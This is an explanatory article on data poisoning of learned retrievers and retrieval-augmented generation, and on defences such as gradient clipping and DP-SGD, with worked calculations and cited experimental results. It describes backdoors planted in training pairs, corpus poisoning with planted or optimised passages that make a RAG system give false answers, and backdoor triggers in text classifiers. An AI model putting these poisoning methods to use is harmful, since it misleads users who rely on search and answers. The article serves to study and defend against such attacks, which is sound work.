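# Gradient shaping and other defences against data poisoning in learned retrievers, and their cost in search quality

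## Learned retrievers, where poison enters them, and how damage is measured

A learned retriever is a trained model that scores documents for relevance to a query. Search engines and question-answering systems use such models to pick a few documents out of millions. The model learns relevance from examples, usually pairs of a query and a document that answers it. An attacker can carry out data poisoning by planting or altering training examples so that the trained model scores documents as the attacker wants, or by planting documents in the corpus, the collection that the model searches.

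Researchers have proposed defences at every stage. Gradient shaping limits how far any one training example can move the model. Other methods discard suspect training pairs, combine the contributions of many users more cautiously, train the model on attack documents in advance, or filter documents at search time. A common belief is that stronger defences make search results worse when nobody is attacking. Testing this takes care, because experimenters attack different parts of the system and measure the damage in different ways.

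### How a dense retriever ranks documents

The leading kind of learned retriever is the dense retriever, which turns queries and documents into vectors (long lists of numbers) and ranks documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. The design that most later work copies comes from Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, usually known as DPR. It has two encoders, both built from the pretrained language model BERT. One reads the question $q$, the other reads a passage $p$, and each outputs a vector of 768 numbers. The relevance score is the dot product of the two vectors, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results:

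$$\text{sim}(q,p) = E_Q(q)^{\top} E_P(p)$$

Since a passage's vector does not depend on the question, the system can compute it in advance. Karpukhin and colleagues cut English Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words, encoded them all once, and stored the vectors in an index. When a question arrives, the system encodes only the question and returns the $k$ highest-scoring passages as a ranked list.

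The older alternative, BM25, scores documents by the words they share with the query. It has trouble matching a question about the "bad guy" in a film to a passage that uses the word "villain", whereas a dense retriever can place the two terms close together. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries with answers in Wikipedia, DPR put a passage containing the answer among its first 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25.

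The encoders have since grown larger. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026) describes how large language models have been replacing BERT as the backbone and now lead the main benchmarks. The procedure has hardly changed. The retriever still encodes the query and each document as separate vectors, one for each text, and scores the similarity between the query's vector and each document's.

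### One training step

Training starts with encoders that can already process language but are poor at matching questions to the passages that answer them. Each training step in DPR's main setup uses a batch of 128 questions, each with one relevant passage. The encoders convert the questions and passages into vectors, and the program scores every question against every passage in the batch. It then computes a loss, a number that is large when the relevant passages don't score well above the others. From the loss it computes a gradient, which gives the direction and amount to move each encoder weight to reduce the loss. The program adjusts the weights slightly in that direction, then repeats the process with the next batch. Gradient shaping changes the gradient before the weights are adjusted.

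The loss is a contrastive loss: it pulls a query towards its relevant document and pushes it away from others. For a question $q$ with relevant passage $p^+$ and irrelevant passages $p^-_1, \dots, p^-_n$, known as negatives, it is

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)}}{e^{\text{sim}(q,p^+)} + \sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{\text{sim}(q,p^-_j)}}$$

The fraction is the relevant passage's share of the total. If the relevant passage scores 3 and two negatives score 1 and 0, the share is 0.84 and the loss is 0.17. If the first negative's score rises from 1 to 2.5, the share falls to 0.60 and the loss rises to 0.50. The upward pull on the relevant passage's score equals one minus its share, so it grows from 0.16 to 0.40. A model therefore learns much more from negatives that score close to the relevant passage than from those it ranks far below.

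This makes the choice of negatives important. In-batch negatives require the least extra computation because they are documents belonging to other queries in the same batch, which the encoders have to process anyway. A batch of $b$ queries gives each query $b-1$ of them. According to the survey *Dense Text Retrieval based on Pretrained Language Models* (2022), this allows training with many negatives despite limited GPU memory. Hard negatives are irrelevant documents chosen because they resemble relevant ones. Developers usually take them from the top results of BM25 or of the dense retriever itself, as *SimANS* (2022) notes.

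Karpukhin and colleagues measured what each kind of negative contributes, using the development questions of Natural Questions. With seven negatives per question, drawn from the relevant passages of other questions anywhere in the training set, the answer appeared in the top 20 passages for 63.1% of questions. Taking the seven from the same batch raised this to 69.1%, and enlarging the batch so that each question had 127 raised it to 73.0%. Adding one BM25 hard negative per question, shared across the batch, raised it to 78.0%. This last change improved top-5 accuracy even more, from 55.8% to 65.8%. A defence that interfered with either kind of negative could therefore reduce search quality considerably. In-batch negatives also mean that, in a batch of 128, a poisoned passage enters the loss of the 127 other questions as well as its own.

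### Where poison enters

The most direct way to poison a retriever is to alter its training pairs. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) altered a fifth of DPR's training pairs so that the retriever favoured the attacker's passages whenever a query contained grammatical mistakes. This is a backdoor, behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only when an input contains a trigger. Because a retriever can only return passages in its corpus, they also planted 10,000 passages with similar mistakes among the 21 million, or 0.048% of the collection.

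Some rankers learn from their users' clicks, so users can poison them. Wang and Zuccon (2023), in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*, studied a federated system in which ten participants, such as hospitals, each train a copy of a ranker on their own clicks. They send the resulting weights to a server, which averages them. A malicious participant can poison its own training data by clicking on irrelevant results and ignoring good ones, or it can alter the weights before sending them. False clicks from 20% of participants were enough to do significant harm, except when the honest users clicked almost without error. Altered weights did more damage than false clicks when the attacker tailored them to the server's method of combining contributions, but simply adding statistical noise to the weights mostly did less.

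*Efficient and Robust Online Learning to Rank in Decentralized Systems* (2026) considers the same two threats in networks where participants exchange weights directly. It treats false clicks as a weak but realistic attack, and attacks that use inside knowledge as strong ones. The rankers in Wang and Zuccon's experiments were small models that used 46 to 700 precomputed features per document. They are learned retrievers in the broad sense, but they do not encode text, so the results apply to dense retrievers only by analogy.

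An attacker who cannot interfere with training can still poison the corpus. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) assumed an attacker who can add a few texts to a collection, for instance by editing Wikipedia or setting up a website. Their simplest attack needs no knowledge of the retriever. It appends a short passage supporting a false answer to the target question, so the planted text closely resembles the query because it contains the question itself. Other attacks use the retriever's gradients to assemble strings of words that score highly for many queries at once. In *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025) ran one of these against publicly released retrievers without modifying them. They planted 50 passages in a corpus of 2.7 million. At least one planted passage reached the top 20 for 99.4% of test queries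 with Contriever, 43.4% with ANCE, and 12.0% with the version of DPR trained on Natural Questions.

The experiment did not involve poisoning those models' training data, so even a training defence that neutralised every malicious pair would have left the planted passages in place. The system encodes the corpus after training ends, and any document that arrives later gets a vector from the finished encoder like every other. A defence applied during training cannot by itself remove such a document.

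However, training can change the document's score, and retrievers differ greatly in how vulnerable they are. Li and colleagues (2026) also tested 50 planted documents on Natural Questions. The attack succeeded on 94.8% of queries against a fine-tuned Contriever, 5.2% against Qwen3-Embedding and none against GTE. The last two are built on large language models. It is unclear why GTE resisted the attack, because its developers have not published the details of its training and two attempts to reproduce its robustness by changing a smaller model failed. A retriever that resists strings of optimised words may still be vulnerable to fluent text that opens with the user's own question, since good retrievers are designed to rank such relevant text highly.

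### Why retrieval-augmented generation raises the stakes

In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model reads retrieved documents and writes an answer from them. The user may see only the answer and miss an odd document that they could have noticed in a list of search results. The model often reads only a few documents. Zou and colleagues retrieved five per question and planted five texts for each question they targeted. On Natural Questions, planted texts from their simplest attack made up about 96% of the documents retrieved for the targeted questions, and PaLM 2 gave the attacker's answer to 97% of those questions. Without an attack, the same system answered 70% of them correctly. In one example, a few planted sentences make the system name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI.

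### Recall and nDCG@10

Papers often measure ordinary search quality by recall at $k$ or nDCG@10. Recall at $k$ is the share of a query's relevant documents that appear among the first $k$ results. DPR's top-$k$ accuracy is a looser measure, which counts only whether at least one of the $k$ passages contains the answer. Because neither recall nor top-$k$ accuracy reflects the order of results within the list, *BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 18 retrieval datasets that has become a standard test, uses nDCG@10. This measure rewards placing relevant documents near the top and also works where human judges have graded relevance on a scale. The later *Resources for Brewing BEIR* (2023) lists recall at 100 as the benchmark's other standard measure.

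The calculation, in the form that *LaPraDoR* (2022) gives for BEIR, starts from the discounted cumulative gain:

$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \text{nDCG@10} = \frac{\text{DCG@10}}{\text{IDCG@10}}$$

In this version $r_i$ is 1 if the document at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 otherwise, and IDCG@10 is the DCG of the best possible ordering. If a query has two relevant documents and the retriever places them at ranks 1 and 4, the DCG is $1 + 0.431 = 1.431$. The ideal ordering places them at ranks 1 and 2, which gives $1 + 0.631 = 1.631$, so nDCG@10 is 0.88. If an attacker's document then enters at rank 1 and pushes everything else down one place, the relevant documents move to ranks 2 and 5 and nDCG@10 drops to 0.62, while recall at 10 stays at 1.

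If the attacker's document enters at rank 5 instead, below both relevant ones, nDCG@10 stays at 0.88, because the measure gives no credit for a harmful document but subtracts nothing for it. A retriever can therefore keep an excellent score while showing planted text to every user, so security studies need to count planted documents separately.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the intended result. Studies define that result differently.

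| Study | What the attacker controls | What the study counts |
|---|---|---|
| Long and colleagues | 20% of training pairs and 10,000 planted passages | Queries with at least one planted passage in the top $k$, for $k$ from 5 to 50 |
| Li and colleagues (2025) | 1 to 50 planted passages, aimed at queries in general | Unseen queries with at least one planted passage in the top 20 |
| Zou and colleagues | Five planted texts for each chosen question | Questions to which the language model gives the attacker's answer |
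| Wang and Zuccon | 10% to 40% of participants | No success rate; the fall in nDCG@10 |

Counting the poisoned documents retrieved can rank attacks differently from counting the answers changed. Zou and colleagues compared several attacks on Natural Questions. One planted strings of optimised but meaningless words, which took about 99% of the five retrieval places but changed only 1% of the answers, because they gave the language model no answer to repeat. Another planted plausible false passages without the question in front. These took only about 48% of the places but changed 69% of the answers.

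*Defending Against Knowledge Poisoning Attacks During Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that a planted text must reach the top $k$ before it can mislead the language model. So an attack's success rate based on answers should normally be no higher than its top-$k$ rate. How much lower it is depends on the text and the language model, and there is no conversion factor between the two rates.

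Studies that share a definition can also be hard to compare, because the rate rises with the length of the retrieved list and the number of planted documents. Long and colleagues tested their backdoored DPR on Natural Questions with ungrammatical queries and measured a rate of 18.9% at $k=5$ and 46.0% at $k=50$. In the 2025 experiments by Li and colleagues, the rate against ANCE on the same dataset was 1.9% with one planted passage and 43.4% with 50. Li and colleagues also reran the attack's original code against a fine-tuned Contriever and got 48.4% with a single passage, whereas the paper that introduced the attack reported 0.5%. They suspect a typing error in the original paper.

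Long and colleagues also propose a stricter measure, safe retrieval accuracy, which combines quality and security. It counts a query as a success only if the top $k$ results include the correct passage and no planted ones. On ungrammatical Natural Questions queries at $k=50$, ordinary accuracy was 72.5% and safe accuracy was 42.0%. Ordinary accuracy therefore counted as successes the 30.5% of queries that returned both the correct passage and at least one planted passage.

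### Clean cost, quality under attack and computing time

Clean cost is the ranking quality that a defence loses on ordinary queries when there is no attack. Measuring it takes two runs without an attacker, one with the defence and one without. Suppose a hypothetical retriever has an nDCG@10 of 0.50 without the defence and 0.48 with it, and that under attack these scores fall to 0.30 and 0.45. The clean cost is 0.02, and the defence's benefit under attack is 0.15. A paper that reported only the two scores under attack would hide the clean cost. The units also matter, because a fall from 0.50 to 0.48 is two points on the usual hundred-point scale but 4% of the original score.

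A defence's effect on search quality when there is no attack matters because an operator rarely knows whether an attack is in progress and may have to leave the defence on permanently. Wang and Zuccon made this argument and tested four defences with no malicious participants. Two of them, Krum and Median, lowered nDCG@10 compared with plain averaging. When one participant in ten was malicious, Krum mostly failed to help, and they concluded that its loss of search quality outweighed its protection.

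A poisoned model may also do slightly worse on ordinary queries, a loss that is easy to mistake for the effect of a defence. With no defence running, the backdoor of Long and colleagues lowered top-5 accuracy on clean Natural Questions queries from 68.5% to 67.4%.

A defence can leave the ranking intact and still make the system slower or more expensive to run. For DPR, Karpukhin and colleagues took about 8.8 hours to encode the 21 million passages on eight graphics processors, and another 8.5 hours to build the index on one server. The system could then handle 995 questions a second. If a defence retrains the passage encoder, the operator must repeat the encoding and indexing once after each retraining, whereas a defence that inspects documents at search time slows every query.

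## How gradient shaping limits the pull of a training example

In each training step, the program computes a gradient, which is a list of numbers, one for each weight. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises as that weight increases. If a model has two weights and the gradient is (3, −4), the program lowers the first weight and raises the second. Like an arrow, the gradient has a direction and a length, which here is $\sqrt{3^2+4^2}=5$.

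In most models each training example has its own gradient, and the program averages these over the batch. If $g_i$ is the gradient of example $i$, $B$ the number of examples in the batch and $\eta$ the learning rate (a small number that sets the step size), the weights $\theta$ change as follows:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} g_i$$

A training example with a long gradient moves the model further than one with a short gradient. Researchers developed gradient shaping for classifiers, which assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes and whose loss splits exactly into separate examples. A retriever's contrastive loss doesn't split as neatly, because each query's loss includes other queries' documents.

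### The argument for gradient shaping

Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) proposed gradient shaping in *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* as a defence meant to work without knowledge of the attack. Their argument assumes that the attacker can add examples to the training data but cannot edit the weights or the training program. The attacker can therefore affect the model only through the gradients of the planted examples.

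Poisoned examples tend to produce longer gradients than clean ones. The attacker wants the model to learn something that the rest of the data contradicts or does not contain, so the model at first makes large errors on the poisoned examples, and large errors usually produce long gradients. The difference is greater when a developer resumes training a model that already handles clean data well, because clean examples already produce short gradients.

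Poison gradients also tend to point in a different direction from clean gradients, since planted examples with matching gradients would only train the model to do its ordinary task.

Hong and colleagues conclude that a defence should bound the length of each gradient and reduce the differences in direction between gradients before the program updates the weights. They call this gradient shaping. It should weaken many kinds of attack, because it acts on what the attacks have in common and does not need to identify the poisoned examples.

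Poisoned training data affects a retriever only through gradients, but corpus poisoning bypasses training. The claims about gradient length and direction describe tendencies, and how well they hold depends on how the poison works.

### Feature collision and feature insertion

Hong and colleagues distinguish two poisoning mechanisms. In feature collision, the poison teaches the model the opposite of what clean data teaches about the same features, as when an attacker flips the label of an ordinary example. In feature insertion, the poison teaches the model to associate a new feature, such as a small mark on an image, with the attacker's chosen label. Backdoors work mainly by insertion, because the model has to behave normally whenever the mark is absent.

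They tested both on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For collision, they overlaid pictures of coats on pictures of dresses, kept the label "dress", and added 100 of these images to 10,800 clean ones. The average poison gradient was longer than the average clean one throughout training. The cosine similarity between the two was below zero, on a scale where 1 means they point the same way, 0 means they are at right angles and −1 means they are opposed. These differences were steadier when the coat covered the dress more heavily. The gap in length was wider when they retrained a network that had already learned the clean data.

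For the insertion attack, 1% of the images were given a white square in the corner and the label "coat", and the same network was retrained. The early epochs (passes through the training data) looked much like the collision experiment, but the differences then shrank, and by the end the cosine similarity was close to zero. The network had learned that a white square means "coat", which barely conflicted with anything else it had learned. Once it confidently labelled the patched images "coat", they produced little loss and therefore only small gradients.

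Other work supports the idea that these differences fade. *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021) compared nine backdoor attacks and found that in all nine the loss on poisoned examples fell much faster than the loss on clean ones during the first few epochs. *BackdoorBench* (2024) found the same in most cases, but under BadNets, the patch attack on which Hong and colleagues modelled their white squares, the loss on poisoned training examples was no lower than on clean ones. A limit on gradient length can therefore remove the most from poisoned gradients early in training, at least for backdoors that models learn quickly. If the model learns the trigger anyway, the limit can remove little later.

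Hong and colleagues measured gradients for only a few kinds of poison on one dataset, so their evidence for a general pattern is limited. They inferred what nine published attacks would do from the mechanism each one used. They also compared averaged gradients. Clean gradients that point in many directions partly cancel, so the comparison may exaggerate how much longer a single poison gradient is than a single clean one.

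### DP-SGD, step by step

To test the idea, Hong and colleagues borrowed an existing algorithm, differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, designed this version of it to stop a trained model from revealing details of individual training records. Each step of training begins with a random batch of $L$ examples, for which the program computes every gradient separately. It then shortens any gradient longer than a limit $C$, the clipping norm:

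$$\bar g_i = \frac{g_i}{\max\left(1, \lVert g_i\rVert / C\right)}$$

Here $\lVert g_i\rVert$ is the length of the gradient. With $C=1$, a gradient of length 20 has every entry divided by 20, so it keeps its direction and its length becomes 1. A gradient of length 0.4 stays as it is. Next the program adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise to the total, and divides by $L$:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{L} \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 C^2 I)\right)$$

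The noise is a separate random number for each weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma C$, where $\sigma$ is the noise multiplier. The program then adds $-\eta \tilde g$ to the weights and starts again with a new batch.

Because the noise scales with $C$, halving the clipping norm also halves the noise. *Scalable and Efficient Training of Large Convolutional Neural Networks with Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that the noise multiplier affects the level of privacy, whereas the clipping norm affects only how training converges. It also reports that clipping each example separately takes the most computation, while adding the noise takes almost none. Hong and colleagues print the formula without $C$ in the noise term, which would give the noise multiplier a different meaning whenever $C$ is not 1.

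Clipping limits the length of each example's gradient without changing its direction, although it can change the direction of the total by shrinking the longest gradients. Hong and colleagues rely on noise to address direction. In their account, noise keeps the gradients of several poisoned examples from aligning, so they no longer add up to a large update.

The noise has a weaker effect than the definition of gradient shaping suggests. It is random and unrelated to the clean gradients, so it obscures clean and poisoned contributions alike and doesn't bring poison gradients into line with clean ones. With $C=1$ and $\sigma=1$, the noise along any one chosen direction is typically about 1, which is small beside the combined push of 20 aligned poisons. Across a million weights, however, its total length is about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$, while 100 clipped gradients can add up to at most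 100. Training still works because the noise partly cancels over many steps while a consistent push accumulates, whether it comes from clean or poisoned examples.

Gradient measurements are consistent with this. Hong and colleagues retrained a model on shopping records that included one planted example, using $C=4$ and a noise multiplier of 0.1. DP-SGD reduced the average ratio of poison to clean gradient length from 7.46 to 1.14. It also reduced the standard deviation of the difference in direction across epochs from 0.073 to 0.01. The difference could become steadier without becoming smaller, so the evidence that DP-SGD controls length is stronger than the evidence that it controls direction.

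Hong and colleagues also point out that the noise does more harm late in training, because gradients shrink as a model learns while the noise stays the same size. They suggest scaling the noise to the average gradient length in the previous epoch. An attacker would have to control a large share of the data to manipulate that average. However, scaling the noise this way would take more computation and lose the privacy guarantee.

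### A batch of 100 examples

Suppose that every clean gradient in a batch of 100 has length 1 and points the same way, and that every poison gradient points exactly the opposite way. Leaving out the noise, the total push in the clean direction is:

| Batch | No clipping | Clipping norm 1 | Clipping norm 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 clean, 1 poison of length 20 | 79 | 98 | 39.2 |
| 80 clean, 20 poisons of length 20 | −320 | 60 | 24 |
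| 80 clean, 20 poisons of length 0.4 | 72 | 72 | 24 |

In a batch of 100, let each clean example have a gradient of size 1 and each poison a gradient of size 20 in the opposite direction. Without clipping, a single poison cancels 20 clean examples, and the total is $99-20=79$. Clipping gradients at 1 reduces the poison to the weight of one ordinary example and raises the total to $99-1=98$. With 20 poisons, the unclipped total is $80-400=-320$, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Clipping changes this to $80-20=60$, so the model moves in the right direction, though more slowly than on a clean batch. The attacker now needs more poisons to gain influence, and would need half the batch to stop progress altogether.

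Clipping gradients to a norm of 1 leaves poison gradients of length 0.4 unchanged because they are already shorter than the limit. Lowering the norm to 0.4 shortens the clean gradients but still leaves the poison unchanged, so the poison's opposing push grows from 10% to 25% of the clean push. Attackers can plan for this. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) found that existing poisoning attacks performed poorly against clipping, even without noise, and introduced a new attack that withstands clipping better.

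When the clipping norm is low enough to shorten every gradient, each example carries equal weight, however long its gradient was. Gollapudi, Bertino and Oh (2026), in *Understanding Clipping In Zeroth-Order Optimization*, compare this to voting. They trained a language model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, estimating gradients from changes in the loss along random directions. With 30% of the training labels randomly changed, the model reached 73.7% accuracy with clipping and 68.1% without it. The advantage disappeared once about half the labels were wrong, as it would in a vote. These were random errors in a classifier, and a deliberate attacker could choose more damaging examples.

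Clipping also affects clean examples that are hard for the model. In the experiments by Gollapudi and colleagues, it acted most often on wrongly labelled examples, but also on ambiguous ones with defensible labels. One frequently clipped pair was plainly wrong, since its label implied that an excavator digging up cement meant a child was there. The correct label for another depended on whether "brightly lit" described the buildings in a street scene. Reducing the influence of both kinds improved accuracy on that task, but the same mechanism would reduce quality where unusual examples carry information that the model needs.

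The example of 100 gradients overstates the protection from clipping, because real clean gradients do not all oppose the poison. A backdoor inserts a feature that clean examples seldom contain, so their gradients may be almost at right angles to the poison's. In the batch with 20 long poison gradients, clipping would then reduce the push towards the backdoor from 400 to 20, but the 80 clean gradients would not counteract the remaining push. In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) report that DP-SGD suppressed a backdoor planted with 67 records but failed against one planted with 3,367, and they attribute the failure to this kind of shared direction among poisoned gradients.

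Clipping limits the pull of a poisoned example but does not remove it, which matters even when the poisons are not coordinated. Menon (2020), in *Can gradient clipping mitigate label noise?*, examined the intuition that clipping protects a model by limiting its reliance on any single example. *Optimized Gradient Clipping for Noisy Label Learning* (2024) cites 2020 research finding that clipping the gradients of a model's weights does not effectively counter wrong labels. In a linear model, outliers still influence training after clipping. The remedy the 2024 paper describes acts on the model's predicted probabilities and changes the loss so that it levels off for badly fitting examples. Beyond that point, a worse fit adds almost nothing to the loss, so the example has little pull.

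### How it differs from related methods

Outlier removal tries to identify and discard poisoned examples, whereas DP-SGD keeps every example and limits its influence. Hong and colleagues concede that successful removal also meets their definition, since removing the poison also removes its gradients. They object that it depends on recognising the poison, which is difficult when planted examples look ordinary. Newer filters inspect the gradients. In *GradSentry*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how widely each example's gradient spreads over different directions in the output layer of a language model, and discarded the examples with the widest spread. On the WebQA question-answering dataset, the filter caught every poisoned example, but more than 40% of what it discarded was clean. Those clean examples were lost entirely, while clipping would only have reduced their influence.

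Many developers already use gradient clipping to keep training stable, but they usually clip after averaging the batch, as Abadi and colleagues note. A retriever whose training code includes "gradient clipping" therefore does not necessarily have gradient shaping. Clipping the average gives little protection from poison, because the average already mixes poisoned and clean gradients, and shortening it cannot separate them. In the batch with one long poison, the average push is 0.79, which a limit of 1 leaves unchanged. With 20 long poisons, the average is −3.2, and clipping shortens it to −1, so the model still moves backwards.

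Penalties on input gradients limit a different quantity: how much the loss changes when someone alters the input, for example by brightening a pixel, while the weights stay fixed. Penalising large input gradients makes the trained model less sensitive to small changes in its input. Hong and colleagues point out that such methods assume clean training data and need a computationally intensive second round of gradient calculations.

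Differential privacy is the guarantee that DP-SGD was built to provide, and it concerns the whole training procedure. Let $d$ and $d'$ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be a randomised training procedure. It satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy if, for every set $S$ of possible trained models,

$$\Pr[M(d)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(d')\in S] + \delta$$

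A small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean that adding or removing one record barely changes the odds of any outcome. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (2019) proved that private training therefore resists an attacker who controls only a few records. This protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records grows, because for $k$ records the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ becomes $e^{k\varepsilon}$. With $\varepsilon=1$, the factor is about 2.7 for one record and 22,000 for ten, so the guarantee for ten records rules out almost nothing.

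Oprea and Jagielski (2021), in *Does Differential Privacy Defeat Data Poisoning?*, object that the privacy guarantee makes the wrong comparison. It compares a private model trained on poisoned data with a private model trained on clean data, which does not show whether either is better than an ordinary model. For example, a procedure that ignored its training data would be perfectly private but useless. They found that a private method without gradient clipping made classifiers more vulnerable to poisoning, while clipping without noise often helped, and they attribute much of DP-SGD's success against poisoning to the clipping.

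DP-SGD's formal privacy guarantee is useful when an operator needs proof that a model resists poisoning. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) combines the noise in DP-SGD with noise added to each test input. For small image classifiers, this can certify that a prediction will stay the same under any attack that changes a limited number of training examples and alters the input by a limited amount. Clipping alone cannot support such a certificate, because there is no formal privacy guarantee without noise. Hong and colleagues, who did not need a certificate, ignored DP-SGD's privacy accounting and looked for settings that weakened attacks with little loss of accuracy, including settings with no noise.

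## What gradient shaping has achieved against poisoned classifiers

Researchers have tested gradient shaping mainly on classifiers. Hong and colleagues first tested it in 2020 on small models that classified shopping records and images. Others have since tried it on text classifiers, including a language model with three billion parameters. These experiments measure how often an attack succeeds and how many ordinary inputs the model still labels correctly, but they don't measure ranking. No formula converts lost classification accuracy into lost nDCG@10.

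Hong and colleagues report relative accuracy drop, which is the fall in accuracy divided by the accuracy of a normal model trained on clean data. If accuracy falls from 80% to 72%, the relative drop is 0.10. They trained models with DP-SGD or the matching version of Adam, another common training algorithm. In most experiments they varied the clipping norm without adding noise, then fixed the clipping norm and varied the noise multiplier.

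### One poisoned record

In the stealthiest attack, the attacker plants a single record to make the model mislabel one chosen test input, the target. The attacker slightly alters a genuine example of another class until the model's internal representation of it is close to that of the target. The example keeps its correct label, so a person checking the data would see nothing wrong. Training on it can expand the region the model assigns to that class to include the target.

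Hong and colleagues trained each model on clean data for 100 epochs, then retrained it for 50 epochs with one poison added. They tried up to 100 poisons against each target and counted the attack as a success if any of them made the model misclassify the target at any point in retraining, as long as overall accuracy barely fell. This scoring favours the attacker, and the percentages come from few targets. On Purchase-100, a set of shopping records in 100 classes, the attack succeeded on 34 of 73 targets (46.58%) without a defence.

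| Dataset and model | Defence | Attack success | Relative accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | None | 46.58% | – |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | Clipping norm 0.1 | 9.33% | Below 0.1 |
| Purchase-100, logistic regression | Clipping norm 4, noise multiplier 0.01 | 8.97% | Below 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | None | 50% | – |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping norm 0.1 | 21% | 0.48 |
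| CIFAR-10, convolutional network | Clipping with noise multiplier 0.4 | 21.21% | 0.15 |

The defence did best on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, where a clipping norm of 1 cut attack success to 1.33% with a relative drop of 0.04. It did worst on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, where clipping alone more than halved attack success but the model lost nearly half its accuracy.

Adding noise normally lowers accuracy, so the improvement from 0.48 to 0.15 with noise on CIFAR-10 probably comes from a looser clipping norm. On the other two datasets, Hong and colleagues used a higher clipping norm with noise than for clipping alone, and they probably did the same here. If so, the improvement shows how much very tight clipping hurts accuracy and isn't evidence that noise helps.

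Many developers start from a model that someone else trained, so Hong and colleagues also tested the defence at each stage alone. On Purchase-100, using it only for retraining reduced single-poison success from 46.58% to 17.81%. Using it only for the earlier training on clean data, and then retraining without it on the poisoned data, gave 16.67%. They suggest that the first stage had left the model more confident about inputs near the boundary between classes, so that changing a label took a larger change in the weights. Their evidence is a model trained on two crescents of points, which may not resemble the larger models.

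### Several poisoned records

An attacker who can plant one record can usually plant more. On Purchase-100, attackers allowed several poisons succeeded against at least 94.67% of targets at every clipping norm tested. Lowering the norm from 8 to 0.1 increased the average number of poisons they needed from 1.08 to 5.43, with a relative accuracy drop of only 0.011. But the training set held 10,000 records, so 5.43 poisons are only about 0.05% of the data. Norms below 0.1 lowered accuracy without making the attack harder.

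Noise stopped most of these attacks but greatly reduced the model's accuracy. With a clipping norm of 4 and a noise multiplier of 0.4, the attack success rate fell to 7.14% and a successful attack needed 27.5 poisons on average, but the model lost about three quarters of its accuracy (a relative drop of 0.748). For a small neural network on the same data, a noise multiplier of 1 cut the attack success rate to zero, with a relative accuracy drop of 0.612. Both models would mislabel most ordinary records, so neither setting is usable.

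### Attacks on overall accuracy

To simulate an attacker who wants the model to perform badly in general, Hong and colleagues trained a linear model to tell coats from dresses and added poisons numbering up to 40% of the 10,800 clean pictures. In the simpler attack, the poisons were ordinary pictures with switched labels. At the 40% level, they caused a small relative accuracy drop of 0.028 without a defence. A clipping norm of 4 cut the drop by more than half, to 0.011, but adding noise made the result worse.

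A stronger attack, which Steinhardt, Koh and Liang published in 2017, caused a relative drop of 0.178. Clipping norms between 4 and 8 did not reduce the drop, and a norm of 2 increased it to 0.217. Adding noise made little difference.

The reason is that the 4,320 pictures added by the attack were copies of only three pictures. Of these, 3,970 showed the same coat, and the other 350 were copies of two pictures of dresses. A linear model can draw only one straight boundary. It fitted that boundary to the copies first, and the clean pictures then moved it only slightly. During training the model fitted over 90% of the poisons but labelled fewer than 80% of the clean pictures correctly. In the label-switching attack it fitted fewer than 30% of the poisons, which were scattered among clean pictures with conflicting labels.

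Clipping works poorly against duplicate poisons, because the 3,970 coats have identical gradients that still point in the same direction after clipping. Hong and colleagues call the attack unrealistic, and a search for duplicates would detect the version they tested, but poisons can have similar gradients without being identical.

### Poisoned text classifiers

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Data Poisoning in Text Classification with Differential Privacy*, tested the method against backdoors. They put the phrase "differential privacy" at the start of a few training texts and mislabelled those texts, so that the model would learn to give the wrong label whenever the phrase appeared. They planted 100 such texts among 25,000 film reviews from IMDb, 500 among 560,000 Wikipedia descriptions from DBPedia, and 25 among 5,452 short questions from TREC. They attacked a simple model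 that averages word vectors, a convolutional network and BERT.

They measured attack success as the share of test texts that received the attacker's label with the trigger, minus the share that received it without the trigger, so the figure can fall slightly below zero. They report the clipping norm and noise multiplier for their privacy settings, but no values of $\varepsilon$. The table below shows BERT's accuracy, then attack success, at the mildest setting of each kind that brought attack success below 20%.

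| Dataset | No defence | Clipping alone | Noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 88.2%, 90.7% | 84.8%, −0.9% | 86.4%, 4.3% |
| DBPedia | 95.6%, 75.1% | 99.2%, −0.2% | 99.1%, 0.0% |
| TREC | 95.8%, 100% | 62.0%, 16.0% | 40.4%, 0.0% |

On IMDb and DBPedia, the defence almost eliminated the backdoor while lowering accuracy by at most 3.4 points. For six of the nine combinations of model and dataset, at least one setting brought attack success below 5% while lowering accuracy by about five points or less. The three failures were all on TREC. Xu and colleagues suggest that text length is the cause, because a TREC question averages 11 words and an IMDb review 292, so a two-word trigger makes up much more of the question.

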